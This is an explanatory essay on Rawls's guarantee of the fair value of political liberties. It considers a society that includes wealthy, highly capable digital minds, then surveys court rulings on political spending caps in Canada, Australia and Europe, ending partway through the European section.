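# The fair value of political liberties when some members are digital minds with far greater wealth and ability

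## Formal rights, fair value and digital minds

The fair value of the political liberties is a requirement in the theory of justice of John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher. Most democracies give every adult citizen the same legal rights to vote, stand for office, speak on politics and organise. Rawls thought justice also requires that citizens who are equally able and equally motivated have roughly equal chances of influencing the government, whether they are rich or poor. He was writing about humans, but some philosophers now ask what democratic equality would mean in a society that also contained digital minds, meaning AI systems or emulated brains (working computer models of a brain) whose interests matter morally. Such minds might be far richer than human citizens and far better at most kinds of work, including politics.

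### Holding a right and being able to use it

A bus driver and the owner of a chain of car dealerships live in the same city and disagree about a new parking tax. The law gives each of them one equal vote and the same right to run for the council, write to the newspaper or start a campaign group. But the driver works evenings, when the council meets, and has perhaps $50 to spare. The owner can pay for a month of radio advertisements, give money to every candidate who opposes the tax, hire a lawyer to draft an alternative and take an afternoon off to explain it to council members. The owner can therefore do much more than the driver with the same rights, without breaking a rule or bribing anyone.

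Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, described this gap by distinguishing a liberty from its worth. For Rawls, poverty does not take away the driver's liberty, because the law still permits the driver to campaign and forbids others to interfere, but it makes that liberty less useful to the driver. Rawls admitted that this distinction was only a definition and settled nothing by itself. He introduced it to answer an old complaint from radical democrats and socialists that equal rights are "merely formal" in a society where the wealthy can steer legislation.

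The driver and the owner share the same formal political liberties, which are the legal rights to vote, stand for office, speak on politics and organise. All members of the community hold these rights equally. This list is slightly wider than Rawls's. Krishnamurthy notes in *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value* that Rawls never gave a complete list, and usually mentioned voting and holding office as examples. He placed political speech under freedom of thought, a separate basic liberty. The separation matters for campaign finance, where a rule that protects one liberty may restrict the use of another.

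### The two principles and the proviso

Rawls's theory has two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to an adequate set of basic liberties that is compatible with the same set for everyone else. These liberties include freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the integrity of the person and the protections of the rule of law. The second principle permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. The first principle takes priority when the two conflict, so a government may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of another basic liberty, and never to make the economy grow faster.

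A society that satisfies Rawls's second principle can still contain rich and poor, so the worth of most liberties will vary from person to person. For example, a wealthy believer can afford a pilgrimage to a distant shrine and a poor one cannot. Rawls saw no injustice in this so long as no other arrangement would leave the worst-off with more. He made an exception only for the political liberties, and a proviso in the first principle guarantees their fair value. He added the proviso to the principle's wording after *A Theory of Justice*. *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* gives the earlier and later wordings side by side.

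The proviso requires that people who are "similarly gifted and motivated" have about the same chance of shaping policy and of reaching positions of authority, whatever their economic and social class. It does not require that everyone end up with the same influence or take part to the same degree. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, expected that in a well-governed state only a small fraction of people might give much of their time to politics, and he wanted that fraction to come more or less equally from all parts of society.

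The proviso also does not cancel differences in talent. Under Rawls's formula, the driver has a complaint if the car dealer wins the argument over parking because he could buy radio time, but not if he wins because he is a better speaker. This exemption for talent looks harmless enough among human beings, but less obviously so when one of the speakers is a digital mind that argues better than any human.

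Rawls did not think universal suffrage alone could secure fair value, because he expected people with greater private means to use them to control public debate and, in time, legislation. He suggested public money for political parties and a wide distribution of property, and in the 1981 lecture he added limits on large donations. He left the details open, saying that societies would have to proceed by trial and error.

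### What counts as a digital mind

Researchers define digital minds differently. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) includes only computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) instead uses observable traits, including stable goals, a coherent personality, an ability to learn and general intelligence, and leaves open whether systems with these traits have subjective experience.

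A third approach comes from Rawls's own theory. He held that two "moral powers" make someone a full member of society: a sense of justice, and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person with political claims. Anyone who thinks feeling is the basis of moral status will reject this. On their argument, though, a Rawlsian cannot dismiss digital members merely by denying that machines are conscious.

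Whether any current AI system has moral status is disputed. The AI company Anthropic calls its own model's status "deeply uncertain", according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and that granting them personhood would be disastrous. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think no current system qualifies, and expect the two moral powers to appear only if developers deliberately build them in. Shiller considers digital minds still largely hypothetical.

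In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people with relevant expertise when the first digital mind would exist. The median estimates were a 4.5% probability by 2025, 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. The researchers warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already take the idea seriously, so the figures are better evidence of wide uncertainty than of any date.

No AI system has political rights, and some US legislators are trying to keep it that way. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal status or to declare that they are not conscious. Wisconsin's bill would have barred AI systems from holding any legal rights or responsibilities. Four such bills have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay that opposes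 them.

Public opinion may not move quickly either. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey expected that ten years after the first digital mind appeared, 30% of citizens would favour giving such minds civil rights, such as self-ownership, beyond basic protection from harm. A digital member with a vote is therefore hypothetical, and current law is moving away from allowing one.

### Why digital minds might become rich

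In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe several ways in which digital minds could differ from humans. They focus mainly on welfare, or how much good a digital mind could get from a given amount of resources, but some of these differences are also relevant to wealth.

Digital minds are software, which can be copied exactly and almost instantly wherever there is hardware to run it, and people will keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost. Every human tax lawyer needs years of training, but once one digital tax lawyer has been trained, its copies don't need to repeat the training.

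Digital minds may also have lower living costs than humans. A digital mind pays for computing and electricity instead of housing, food and transport, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of the hardware to fall well below the cost of supporting a human body. They imagine a case in which the energy that keeps one person alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year. They also consider it likely that, given enough hardware, digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people.

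Digital minds may also have an advantage in skill. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that even without anything like superintelligence, an artificial person would know more fields than any human does and could easily split into several agents. They see this as a particular difficulty for Rawls, because his account of why people need principles of justice assumes that they are roughly similar in physical and mental powers, so that no one can dominate the rest.

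These features could help digital minds build wealth faster than humans. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a human accountant and a digital one each earn $80,000 a year. The human spends $70,000 on living expenses and saves $10,000. The digital accountant spends $10,000 on computing and power and saves $70,000. If it works as ten copies that pool their savings, the pool grows by $700,000 a year.

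This calculation assumes a fixed wage, but if anyone can make more copies, the copies will compete for work. Shulman and Bostrom note that this could push wages down towards the subsistence level of a machine. In the example, pay for accountancy would fall from $80,000 towards $10,000. The human could no longer live on it, and the digital accountant would save almost nothing. Cheap copying could produce a vast population of poor digital minds as easily as a small number of rich ones. To be individually rich, digital minds would presumably need to own something scarce, such as hardware, capital acquired before wages fell, or a skill that others could not copy. Fast thinking has a similar limit, since it requires more hardware, which someone has to pay for.

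### Members, outside owners and tools

Wealth that comes from digital work could reach politics in three ways, and fair value bears differently on each.

Digital minds might be members of the political community, with political rights in it. Fair value is guaranteed to all members, so a digital member too poor to get a hearing would have the same complaint as the bus driver. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that a system with both moral powers would be entitled to full political rights, but they doubt that the rules for humans could simply carry over. "One person, one vote" relies on persons being easy to count, and a mind that can duplicate itself and later merge with its duplicates is hard to count.

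Digital minds might instead be outsiders who own property. Non-human owners already exist. Corporations make contracts and hold assets as legal persons, as a law professor quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* explains. A digital mind with that kind of standing would have no vote and no claim to equal influence under the proviso. Its advertisements would still reach voters, and could crowd out those of members who do have such a claim.

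The AI systems might instead be tools of rich humans, which is the only one of these situations that exists today. They could be tools whether or not they have interests. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an AI called Emma with a mind much like an adult human's. She may not vote, own property, make contracts of her own accord or even develop political opinions, because the company that built her does not want to annoy its users. Any money or persuasive power Emma produces goes to someone else. Shiller expects virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters to be the most numerous digital minds in the median forecast, and suggests that regular conversation with them could give their makers substantial control over what people believe.

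Opinions differ on which humans would gain most from AI as a tool. Jackson, in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, predicts that it may concentrate wealth and power until only a façade of democracy is left. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) describes AI as amplifying what every political actor could already do, and gives the example of a challenger with no money for advertisements or campaign staff. Both could be right, because a cheap tool that helps a poor candidate make a first advertisement also helps a rich candidate make many more.

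### One million humans and a thousand digital members

Suppose a political community has one million human members, who can each spend $100 a year on politics, and 1,000 digital members, who can each spend $1 million a year.

| | Members | Share of votes | Annual budget for each | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human members | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | $100 | $100 million | about 9% |
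| Digital members | 1,000 | 0.1% | $1 million | $1 billion | about 91% |

Every member has one vote and the same freedom to speak, so formal equality is complete. Yet a digital member can spend 10,000 times as much as a human who is equally able and cares equally about politics. If money brings influence, Rawls's proviso rules out this kind of inequality. However, the 91% is a share of spending, and the share of influence may be much smaller.

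The other two situations could involve the same money. If the 1,000 digital minds were outsiders, they would lose their 0.1% of the votes but keep the billion dollars. If they were tools of 1,000 wealthy humans, their owners would cast those votes and spend the billion, which is a familiar problem of human plutocracy with a new source of income. The example also assumes that the number of digital members stays fixed. If each of them made 999 copies, and every copy had a vote, each group would have a million votes.

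A cap on political contributions does not limit independent expenditures. A contribution is money that someone gives to a candidate, a party or a political committee. An independent expenditure is money that someone spends on election advocacy without coordinating with a candidate, as when a donor buys a television advertisement directly. Suppose the community caps each member's contributions at $1,000 a year and does nothing else. The digital members can then contribute at most $1 million in total, while the humans can contribute up to $100 million. But the digital members still have $999 million for independent expenditures.

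Proposed remedies for such a gap include caps on contributions and spending, a ban on political spending by non-members, and public funding such as democracy vouchers (fixed-value coupons that each eligible person can give to a candidate). Other proposals include different political rights for minds that can copy themselves, wider ownership of wealth, limits on what is at stake in politics, and sortition, which means choosing decision-makers by lot from the membership.

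## The case for guaranteeing equal chances of political influence

A cap on independent expenditures would stop a digital member from spending its own money to spread its opinions. Rawls thought that fair value could justify such restrictions. He argued for guaranteeing fair value mainly in section 36 of *A Theory of Justice* and in the 1981 lecture, but never put the whole argument in one place. Queralt and González-Ricoy, in *The ballot and the wallet*, quote the philosopher Niko Kolodny's description of the guarantee as "one of the darkest corners" of the theory. They find four arguments for it in Rawls's work and reject three.

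### From equal representation to equal chances

Rawls begins with the original position, a thought experiment in which representatives choose principles for society without knowing whether the people they represent are rich or poor, gifted or ordinary. Because nobody knows whom a biased rule would favour, everyone gets equal consideration. Rawls wanted the constitution to preserve this equality as far as practicable. A state has final authority over its territory, backs that authority with force and shapes people's life prospects. Those who must obey its laws should therefore have an equal right to take part in making them.

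Equal votes do not give citizens equal chances of political influence if the rich control public debate. Rawls expected wealthier citizens to gain the most weight on questions where they usually agree, and these tend to be the questions on which their advantages depend. Shared convictions are enough to give them this weight, without any bribery. For example, fifty employers who have never met can each pay for advertisements against a minimum wage.

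A group that wins control of the legislature can use the law to keep it, by rewriting the tax code and the rules of the next election. A shop that overcharges, by contrast, may lose its customers to another shop. Rawls therefore considered political injustice graver and longer lasting than market failures. He also expected poorer citizens to become apathetic once they saw that nobody would listen.

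Rawls put the guarantee of equal chances of political influence in his first principle because he did not trust the second to protect them. The second principle's rule on economic inequality, the difference principle, sets no limit on the gap between rich and poor. A policy that raised each human's income by $500 a year and each digital member's by $500,000 would satisfy this rule if no alternative gave the humans more.

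The guarantee of fair value also helped Rawls answer the familiar complaint that the difference principle ignores how far the rich pull ahead. As Edmundson (2014) explains in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, Rawls replied that the principles work together, and that a society must limit wealth gaps for the sake of political equality before it applies the difference principle. Edmundson thinks the danger of political domination makes the guarantee necessary, and that the framers of a constitution should not leave it to ordinary legislation.

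Rawls never explained clearly how the representatives in the original position would arrive at the guarantee. Edmundson (2020), in *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?*, reconstructs the reasoning by comparing Rawls's theory with an otherwise identical rival that keeps equal votes, free speech and the difference principle but lacks the guarantee. A representative who chooses the rival may win a higher income for a poor client, at the risk that a richer class will take over the legislature and gain the power to take that income back. Rawls has a strong case for giving up the extra income if a takeover is likely, but if the rich would gain only a little more influence, the representative needs some other reason to refuse the money.

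### Why only the political liberties

Rawls had to explain why he guaranteed fair value only for the political liberties. He did not think political life was the highest form of life, and he expected most citizens of a large modern state to care more about their other freedoms.

Rawls argued that guaranteeing the fair value of every liberty would be a mistake under any interpretation. Equal shares of all income and wealth would be irrational, because a society needs some inequality to organise work efficiently. A fixed minimum for everyone would be superfluous, because the difference principle already secures as much as possible for the worst-off. If the state instead paid people according to the cost of their deepest commitments, a believer whose faith requires a distant pilgrimage would get more public money than a neighbour who prays at home, and Rawls expected this to cause bitter religious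 conflict.

Political influence is also competitive, unlike worship, where a pilgrim's journey is worth no less because a richer pilgrim makes it too. Rawls compared the political process to a public facility with limited space, where people with greater means can crowd out the rest. If a legislator has ten hours a week for meetings and lobbyists for the digital members take nine, the humans have one left, even though they have kept all their rights and money. Similarly, in the community of one million humans and 1,000 digital members, the digital members' spending reduces the humans' $100 million from all of the political money to about 9% of it.

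Competition cannot be the whole explanation, since people also compete for jobs, and Rawls protects fair access to most jobs only under the second principle. Queralt and González-Ricoy add that political power extends further than other kinds of power. Laws override the rules of families, firms and churches, officials may use physical force to enforce them, and leaving a country is far harder than leaving a job. A group with too much power over the legislature can write the labour law that even an employer with too much power over a workplace must obey.

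### Better laws and a sense of justice

The simplest argument for the guarantee is that it leads to more just laws. Queralt and González-Ricoy doubt that this is enough to justify it. Citizens with equal influence can still vote to take away a minority's rights. Rawls accepted that whether equal influence improves legislation on the whole is a question for social scientists. Even if the public gains, one vote among millions does little to protect the person who casts it.

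An argument from results might also favour giving some people more power. Estlund, in *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, points out that Rawls was open to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's proposal to give wiser citizens extra votes. Rawls wrote that such a system "may be perfectly just" if the citizens with fewer votes would accept it because it better protected their other liberties. Estlund concludes that the guarantee is meant to stop wealth from buying influence and does not require equal influence as such.

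On this reading, Rawls's theory would forbid the digital members from outspending humans by 10,000 to one. It might still allow each of them a second vote, if they were wiser voters and this made the humans' freedoms safer. Estlund does not recommend plural voting in practice, and mentions the risk that people would abuse it.

Another of Rawls's arguments doesn't depend on the quality of laws. He thought that the representatives in the original position would avoid principles that people could not bear to live under. The suffragettes and the American civil rights movement show that many people find exclusion from the vote unbearable, but Queralt and González-Ricoy note that these campaigners were demanding formal equality. Someone who already has a vote might reasonably give up some influence for a higher income.

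Rawls also thought that political participation develops the sense of justice, because it makes people consider interests besides their own. Steven Wall, a critic of this part of the theory, replied that people can learn this in families and workplaces. Harry Brighouse, who is more sympathetic, has suggested that people may even learn it better by suffering or observing mild injustices. Even if only politics could develop a sense of justice, it would not follow that everyone needs equal influence.

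Krishnamurthy (2012), in *Reconceiving Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, tries to repair this argument. She starts from Rawls's view that everyone can pursue their own aims more easily in a stable society, where citizens willingly follow just rules and the state rarely has to punish them. Citizens, as Rawls conceives of them, regard their capacity to judge what is just as an essential part of themselves. When a political decision takes their judgement into account, they can properly think of the decision as partly theirs. People who care about themselves want what is theirs to succeed, so these citizens will support just institutions without the threat of punishment.

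This explains why citizens need a say, but not why they need an equal one. Krishnamurthy considers a government made up only of men, which must consult women, answer their objections conscientiously and change institutions where necessary. She admits that the women would feel some ownership of its decisions, but argues that they would feel more if they had equal influence, and Rawls's representatives prefer the most stable arrangement, other things being equal. She favours public financing of campaigns for the same reason. A legislature that depended on digital donors but listened politely to humans would be open to the same criticism as her government of men.

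Krishnamurthy's revision of Rawls's argument gives citizens a reason of their own to support the laws, which Rawls's version lacked. Her step from some influence to equal influence is weaker. She thinks it obvious that a sense of ownership grows with a person's share of influence. But in a community of a million people, someone with an equal share, a millionth of the influence, may feel no more attached to a law than someone with half that. She replies to doubts about the psychology by saying her claims concern what free and equal citizens have reason to feel. That may justify a sense of ownership, but it is hard to show that one system would be more stable than another without evidence about how people actually behave.

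### Self-respect and subordination

The argument Queralt and González-Ricoy accept concerns self-respect, which Rawls considered perhaps the most important good that institutions can support. People with self-respect believe that their aims are worth pursuing and that they can pursue them. Rawls thought an inferior position in public life would humiliate people and damage their self-respect, but he said little about why.

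Krishnamurthy argues in *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value* that when a state denies the vote to a racial minority that it could easily include, it treats their judgement about the common good as worth less than other people's. Krishnamurthy adds that the likely results of the exclusion also threaten their self-respect, because legislators can then disregard their interests.

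A poor citizen of a modern democracy still has a vote, so the insult is less obvious. Wall found it implausible that the United States would damage its citizens' self-respect merely by not providing substantial public funding for campaigns. He also thought equal civil liberties and a fair share of wealth might support self-respect well enough.

Queralt and González-Ricoy rebuild the argument around citizens' duties to take one another's aims seriously and to give reasons for political decisions that affect other people. If wealthy citizens can get the laws they want without having to persuade the poor to support them, they have less reason to do either. The poor then live under laws that they cannot easily escape and that others can impose without explanation.

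Wall and Jason Brennan, another critic of Rawls, object that humiliation depends on shared beliefs, and that a society could perhaps learn to see no shame in having less influence. Queralt and González-Ricoy partly agree, but argue that changing these beliefs would not end the subordination, since the people in control could still coerce everyone else. The philosopher Christian Schemmel objects instead that poor citizens can keep their self-respect by joining a lively protest movement. Queralt and González-Ricoy answer that a group with enough control over legislation could ban the movement.

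The argument for guaranteeing equal chances of political influence is strongest against domination. People whose opponents can always get their way have a serious complaint, and a higher income does not obviously resolve it. The argument is weaker against smaller inequalities, because if the rich have somewhat more influence but still lose elections, they have to keep giving reasons to everyone else.

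The digital members are a hard case for this argument because they hold only 0.1% of the votes and cannot win an election without human support. Queralt and González-Ricoy accept that a wealthy minority may legitimately win by persuading a majority, and spending a billion dollars on honest advertising looks more like persuasion than coercion. The complaint of subordination is clearer if candidates cannot afford to run without digital donors, or if the digital members buy so much advertising that voters rarely hear the other side.

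### Wall's objection and the replies

Wall's criticisms suggest that the guarantee fits poorly with the rest of Rawls's theory. Rawls agreed with earlier liberals that the political liberties have less value in themselves than freedom of thought and conscience. He regarded political activity as one good among many and judged political procedures largely by the justice of their results. These views suggest that a reasonable person might accept a little less political influence in exchange for something better, but Rawls's first principle forbids the exchange if the benefit is economic.

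Suppose the digital members offer to invest enough in the community to raise every human's income by $5,000 a year, in return for being allowed to spend freely on politics. The difference principle, taken alone, favours accepting the offer, but the guarantee of fair value rules it out. A human on a low wage could fairly ask why, under a theory that gives so much weight to the worst-off, she cannot trade a little political influence that she may never use for the $5,000.

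One reply draws on Rawls's argument about entrenched power. If the digital members gain control of the legislature, they can later cut their own taxes and leave the humans with less than before, and the humans will no longer be able to stop them. This is a good reason to refuse an offer that hands over control, but a weaker reason to refuse one that gives the digital members only a modest advantage.

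Queralt and González-Ricoy would add that the humans' self-respect is at stake, and Rawls thought his representatives in the original position would go to almost any length to avoid conditions that undermine self-respect. Again, this reply is strongest when the wealthy can impose their will.

Estlund reads the guarantee more narrowly. He argues, against Wall, that it does not protect the political liberties from arguments for unequal votes, since Rawls could hardly have been open to Mill's proposal if it did. Estlund treats the political liberties mainly as instruments for protecting other liberties, and the guarantee as a way to stop wealth from distorting them. This reading makes Rawls's theory more consistent, but the guarantee less egalitarian than many of its defenders want.

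### Equal influence, equal opportunity or enough influence

The replies to Wall support a ban on domination better than they support strict equality, so their strength depends largely on which standard a community adopts.

As Edmundson explains, Rawls's guarantee concerns only the influence people could have if they chose to take part in politics. If a woman who prefers gardening to politics changed her mind, she should be able to have roughly as much influence as other people who take part. Requiring every member to affect political decisions to the same degree is hard to defend, because the gardener would then count as a victim of injustice even if she didn't want to take part.

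Rawls's standard is equal opportunity for influence among people who are similarly able and motivated. Joshua Cohen has defended a very similar principle, and Brighouse has argued that influence should be equally available to all. Kolodny also defends equal opportunity for influence, but he bases it on social equality. In his view, people with less opportunity to influence the decisions that bind them stand below others in a hierarchy, even if the decisions are good.

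A third possibility is a threshold, which requires only that everyone have enough influence. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Equality* (1989) that fairness requires terms of participation that no citizen could reasonably refuse, not equal power over outcomes. A community might try to meet that test by making sure every serious view gets an adequate hearing, while letting some members spend more than others.

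These standards lead to different conclusions about the 1,000 digital members. The table assumes that money brings influence, that all members are equally able and that everyone votes.

| Arrangement | Equal influence? | Equal opportunity for influence? | Enough influence for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans spend $100 each and digital members spend $1 million each | No | No | Only if $100 still buys a hearing |
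| Budgets stay the same, but nobody spends anything on politics | Yes | No | Yes, if votes and ordinary speech are enough |
| The law caps everyone at $100; all digital members spend it, but only one human in ten does | No | Yes | Yes, if $100 buys a hearing |
| The law caps everyone at $1 and everyone spends it | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Under the second arrangement, members have equal influence but unequal opportunity for influence. The digital members aren't using their money, but they could start at any time, and the humans could not match them. Queralt and González-Ricoy's argument about subordination explains why this might matter. A legislator who knows that a member could spend $1 million against her may give way before the member has spent anything.

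Under the $100 cap, the digital members would provide about 1% of political spending, although they make up only 0.1% of the community. A defender of equal opportunity can accept this, because the humans who spent nothing were free to spend just as much. The $1 cap also treats everyone alike, but it leaves about $1 million for all political advocacy in a community of a million people, which is a problem only under the threshold standard.

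A threshold looks like the easiest standard to meet, since public funding alone might lift every human above it. Equal opportunity is much harder to achieve through public funding. Raising each human's political budget from $100 to $1 million would cost nearly $1 trillion a year, about 1,000 times what all the digital members spend. In practice, the community would have to limit what digital members can do with their money, or how much they have.

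But because political influence is competitive, the threshold can rise. A sum that is enough to reach voters when others spend little may be useless once someone else has bought every advertising slot. The community would then have to increase public funding each time the digital members spent more, or cap their spending after all.

A community also needs a way to tell whether it has met the standard it chooses. Edmundson points out that Rawls wanted matters under the first principle to be free of the doubts that surround ordinary legislation. He asks how anyone could measure political influence objectively. An election agency can count dollars, but members with equal budgets may still have unequal chances of influence, and a large difference in spending may change few decisions.

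## Courts that accept equality as a reason to cap political spending

Courts in Canada, Australia and Europe have upheld limits on political money without first measuring anyone's influence. They accept the equality rationale, the argument that the state may limit political spending so that the rich do not drown out others. The US Supreme Court rejects this rationale. Courts that accept it still strike down some limits, usually because a limit leaves people almost no way to reach voters or favours the parties that wrote it.

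### The informed voter in Canada

Canadian judges first endorsed the equality rationale in a challenge to Quebec's referendum law, though the government lost the case. The law allowed only each side's official committee, and groups affiliated with it, to pay for most kinds of campaigning. Robert Libman, a provincial legislator who led the small Equality Party, challenged these rules before a 1992 referendum on constitutional reform.

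In *Libman v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada approved of the aim of Quebec's referendum law, because it thought spending limits could stop the richest people from monopolising a campaign and help voters hear every position. But people who didn't want to join the Yes or No committee could spend up to C$600 on holding a meeting and almost nothing else. The court struck these rules down because Quebec could have protected fairness with a milder restriction, such as a small budget for unaffiliated campaigners.

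The judges also explained why third parties (people and groups other than candidates and political parties) should have lower limits than candidates. Suppose one candidate has ten wealthy supporters and her rival has one. If each supporter could spend as much as a candidate, the first side could spend eleven times the candidate limit and the second only twice the limit.

In 2000, the Canadian Parliament limited third parties to C$150,000 of advertising nationally during an election campaign, and C$3,000 in any one district. Stephen Harper, who then ran a conservative advocacy group and later became prime minister, challenged the limits. The Supreme Court upheld them by six votes to three in *Harper v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2004). The government admitted that the limits restricted free expression, so it had to justify them. The majority held that a "reasoned apprehension" of unfairness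 was enough, without proof that rich advertisers had distorted an election, because this kind of harm is hard to measure.

Harper also argued that the limits violated the right to vote, which Canadian courts interpret as including a right to vote in an informed way. A spending limit can protect this right when a few rich groups would otherwise buy so much of the advertising that voters might hardly hear anyone else. It can also impair the right if it is so low that third parties cannot get their information to voters. The majority held that third parties must have enough room for a modest informational campaign, but have no right to a campaign big enough to decide the election. The dissenting judges thought C$150,000 was too little to communicate effectively with a whole country.

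Legal scholars disagree about how closely the court follows Rawls. Colin Feasby argued after *Libman* that it had adopted a Rawlsian and egalitarian model of elections. Makarenko (2009), in *Fair Opportunity to Participate*, agrees that the court's view resembles Rawls's but argues that both call for equal opportunity for influence, not equal influence. The court's language supports Makarenko's reading, but its test is less demanding than Rawls's standard. Under *Harper*, it is enough that a citizen can afford a modest campaign, even if a political party can spend far more.

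### Ontario's limit on third parties

In 2017 the province of Ontario capped third-party political advertising at C$600,000 for the six months before an election campaign. In 2021 it extended the period to twelve months without raising the cap. After a judge ruled that this violated free expression, the legislature passed the limit again using the notwithstanding clause, which lets Canadian legislatures override some constitutional rights for up to five years at a time. The clause cannot override the right to vote, so the campaign group Working Families and several teachers' unions sued again, arguing that the limit violated that right.

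The same judge now upheld the limit, partly because third parties could still use cheap media such as blogs and social media. The Court of Appeal for Ontario disagreed in *Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc. v. Ontario (Attorney General)* (2023). It considered whether the province had set the restriction carefully and whether the limit allowed a modest informational campaign. The province's experts had called six months appropriate, and the province never explained why it needed twelve. The judge also had not found that C$600,000 would pay for a modest campaign over a year.

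In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada also struck the limit down, by five votes to four. According to the court's *Case in Brief* (2025), the majority held that a limit violates the right to vote if it gives some participants a "disproportionate voice", given their roles in the election. Third parties could spend C$600,000 over the year, with at most C$24,000 in any one district. Political parties could spend without limit for the first six months and up to C$1 million in the next six. The majority concluded that parties could drown out everyone else during a year of ordinary legislative business.

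The majority also considered whether Ontario could justify the violation. According to York University's *The Right to Know* (2025), the majority found that Ontario had the most restrictive rules of the places it compared, since no other place regulated third-party advertising for more than five months before a campaign. The majority did not require identical limits for parties and third parties, but gave little guidance on how large the difference could be.

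Two of the four dissenting judges thought that the right to vote guarantees a chance to take part, not a balanced debate, and that nobody had proved the limit would stop citizens from taking part meaningfully. The other two thought the majority had confused the right to vote, which belongs to citizens, with the freedom of expression of third parties. The "disproportionate voice" test is not very secure, because the court split five to four, and it is vague, because judges have to decide how much of a voice each participant's role deserves.

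The unions had also accused the government of changing the rules to help itself. The lower courts rejected this because the limit applied equally to the government's supporters and opponents. The Supreme Court instead compared what parties and third parties could spend, which let it address an advantage for established parties without deciding what the government had intended.

The campaign group Democracy Watch also argued that a union pooling the money of thousands of people should not face the same limit as one rich person. One of the unions represented about 45,000 teachers, so a C$600,000 limit came to about C$13 for each of them, while a billionaire acting alone could spend the full amount. The Court of Appeal held that the constitution did not require different treatment.

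### Proportionality in Australia

Australia's High Court has inferred a freedom of political communication from the constitution's sections on elections, because voters need information to choose their representatives. The constitution contains no general right to free speech, and the inferred freedom limits what parliaments may do without giving each speaker a personal right.

In *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), the High Court considered a state law that capped donations to a political party at A$5,000 per donor per year and banned donations from property developers. Jeffery McCloy, a developer who wanted to give more, argued that donors were entitled to "build and assert political power". In the leading judgment, four judges replied that letting a few people buy access with large donations would conflict with the principle that everyone should have an equal share in political power.

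These judges set out a test of proportionality. A law that burdens political communication must have a purpose that is compatible with representative government, and must then satisfy three conditions:

- The restriction must be suitable, so that it has a rational connection to the purpose.
- It must be necessary, so that no obvious and practicable alternative would achieve the purpose with less effect on communication.
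- It must be adequate in its balance, so that the benefit is important enough to justify the burden.

The court upheld both the donation cap and the ban on donations from property developers. The cap's main purpose was to prevent corruption, which the judges took to include both quid pro quo corruption, the exchange of money for an official act, and "clientelism", in which politicians come to depend on rich patrons and decide issues to please them. Twomey (2015), in *McCloy v New South Wales*, identifies this broad view of corruption as one of the ruling's two main points of interest. The judges added that uncontrolled wealth could threaten equal participation and that parliaments may act against this risk.

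*McCloy* therefore supports the equality rationale, but it is weaker authority for limits on independent expenditures. Donations can make a politician dependent on a donor in a way that independent advertising may not. New South Wales also capped campaign spending, but McCloy did not challenge that part of the law. *The High Court on Election Funding* (Twomey, 2017) puts the cap at about A$9.3 million for a major party contesting every seat.

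### Caps that favour established parties

In 1991 the Australian Parliament banned political advertising on radio and television during elections and gave parties free airtime instead, with 90% reserved for parties that already had seats. The law claimed to promote equality, but the High Court struck it down in *Australian Capital Television* (1992). The judges accepted that a parliament may stop one voice from drowning out others. But this scheme favoured the established parties and shut out groups that wanted to present their views without standing for election.

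The court also rejected a cap on third-party spending in *Unions NSW v New South Wales* (2019). The state had cut the cap from A$1.05 million to A$500,000. A parliamentary committee had advised the government to check first whether third parties could present their case under the lower cap, but the government produced no evidence that it had checked. As in Ontario, the state lost because it could not explain why it needed the lower cap.

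Australia's first federal caps, which Parliament enacted in 2025, now face similar complaints. From 1 January 2027, a donor may give any one recipient at most A$50,000 a year and a party may spend at most A$90 million on a federal election, as EconoTimes reports in *Australia's Election-Finance Fight Centers on Party Investment Funds* (2026). A separate cap of A$800,000 applies to each seat. Independents object that a party can run general advertisements in a contested seat and count them only towards its national cap, while an independent can spend only A$800,000. In November 2026, independent lawmakers also opposed an amendment that they said would give established parties more room to use investment income.

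Orr (2026), in *Australia's billionaire problem and the 'corruption of the democratic process'*, calls the federal limits generous and too complex, and the two-year delay before they start "suspiciously convenient" for the major parties. Climate 200, in *The Federal Elections Fighting Fund*, accuses those parties of rigging elections, but it funds independents, so it has a stake in the rules. The 1992 and 2019 rulings suggest that a challenger would have a better chance showing that the caps work unequally than attacking caps in general.

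Victoria's parliament fast-tracked new donation laws in June 2026. The opposition leader said her side was "seriously considering" legal action (Daffey, 2026, *Coalition 'seriously considering' legal action over fast-tracked donation laws*).

### Limits and bans under European human rights law

The European Court of Human Rights allows governments to restrict expression only where the restriction is necessary in a democratic society and proportionate. Its best-known ruling against a spending limit concerned Phyllis Bowman, a British anti-abortion campaigner. Before the 1992 general election, she had about 25,000 leaflets distributed in Halifax, comparing the candidates' views on abortion. British law allowed an unauthorised person to spend only £5 on promoting a candidate in a constituency.

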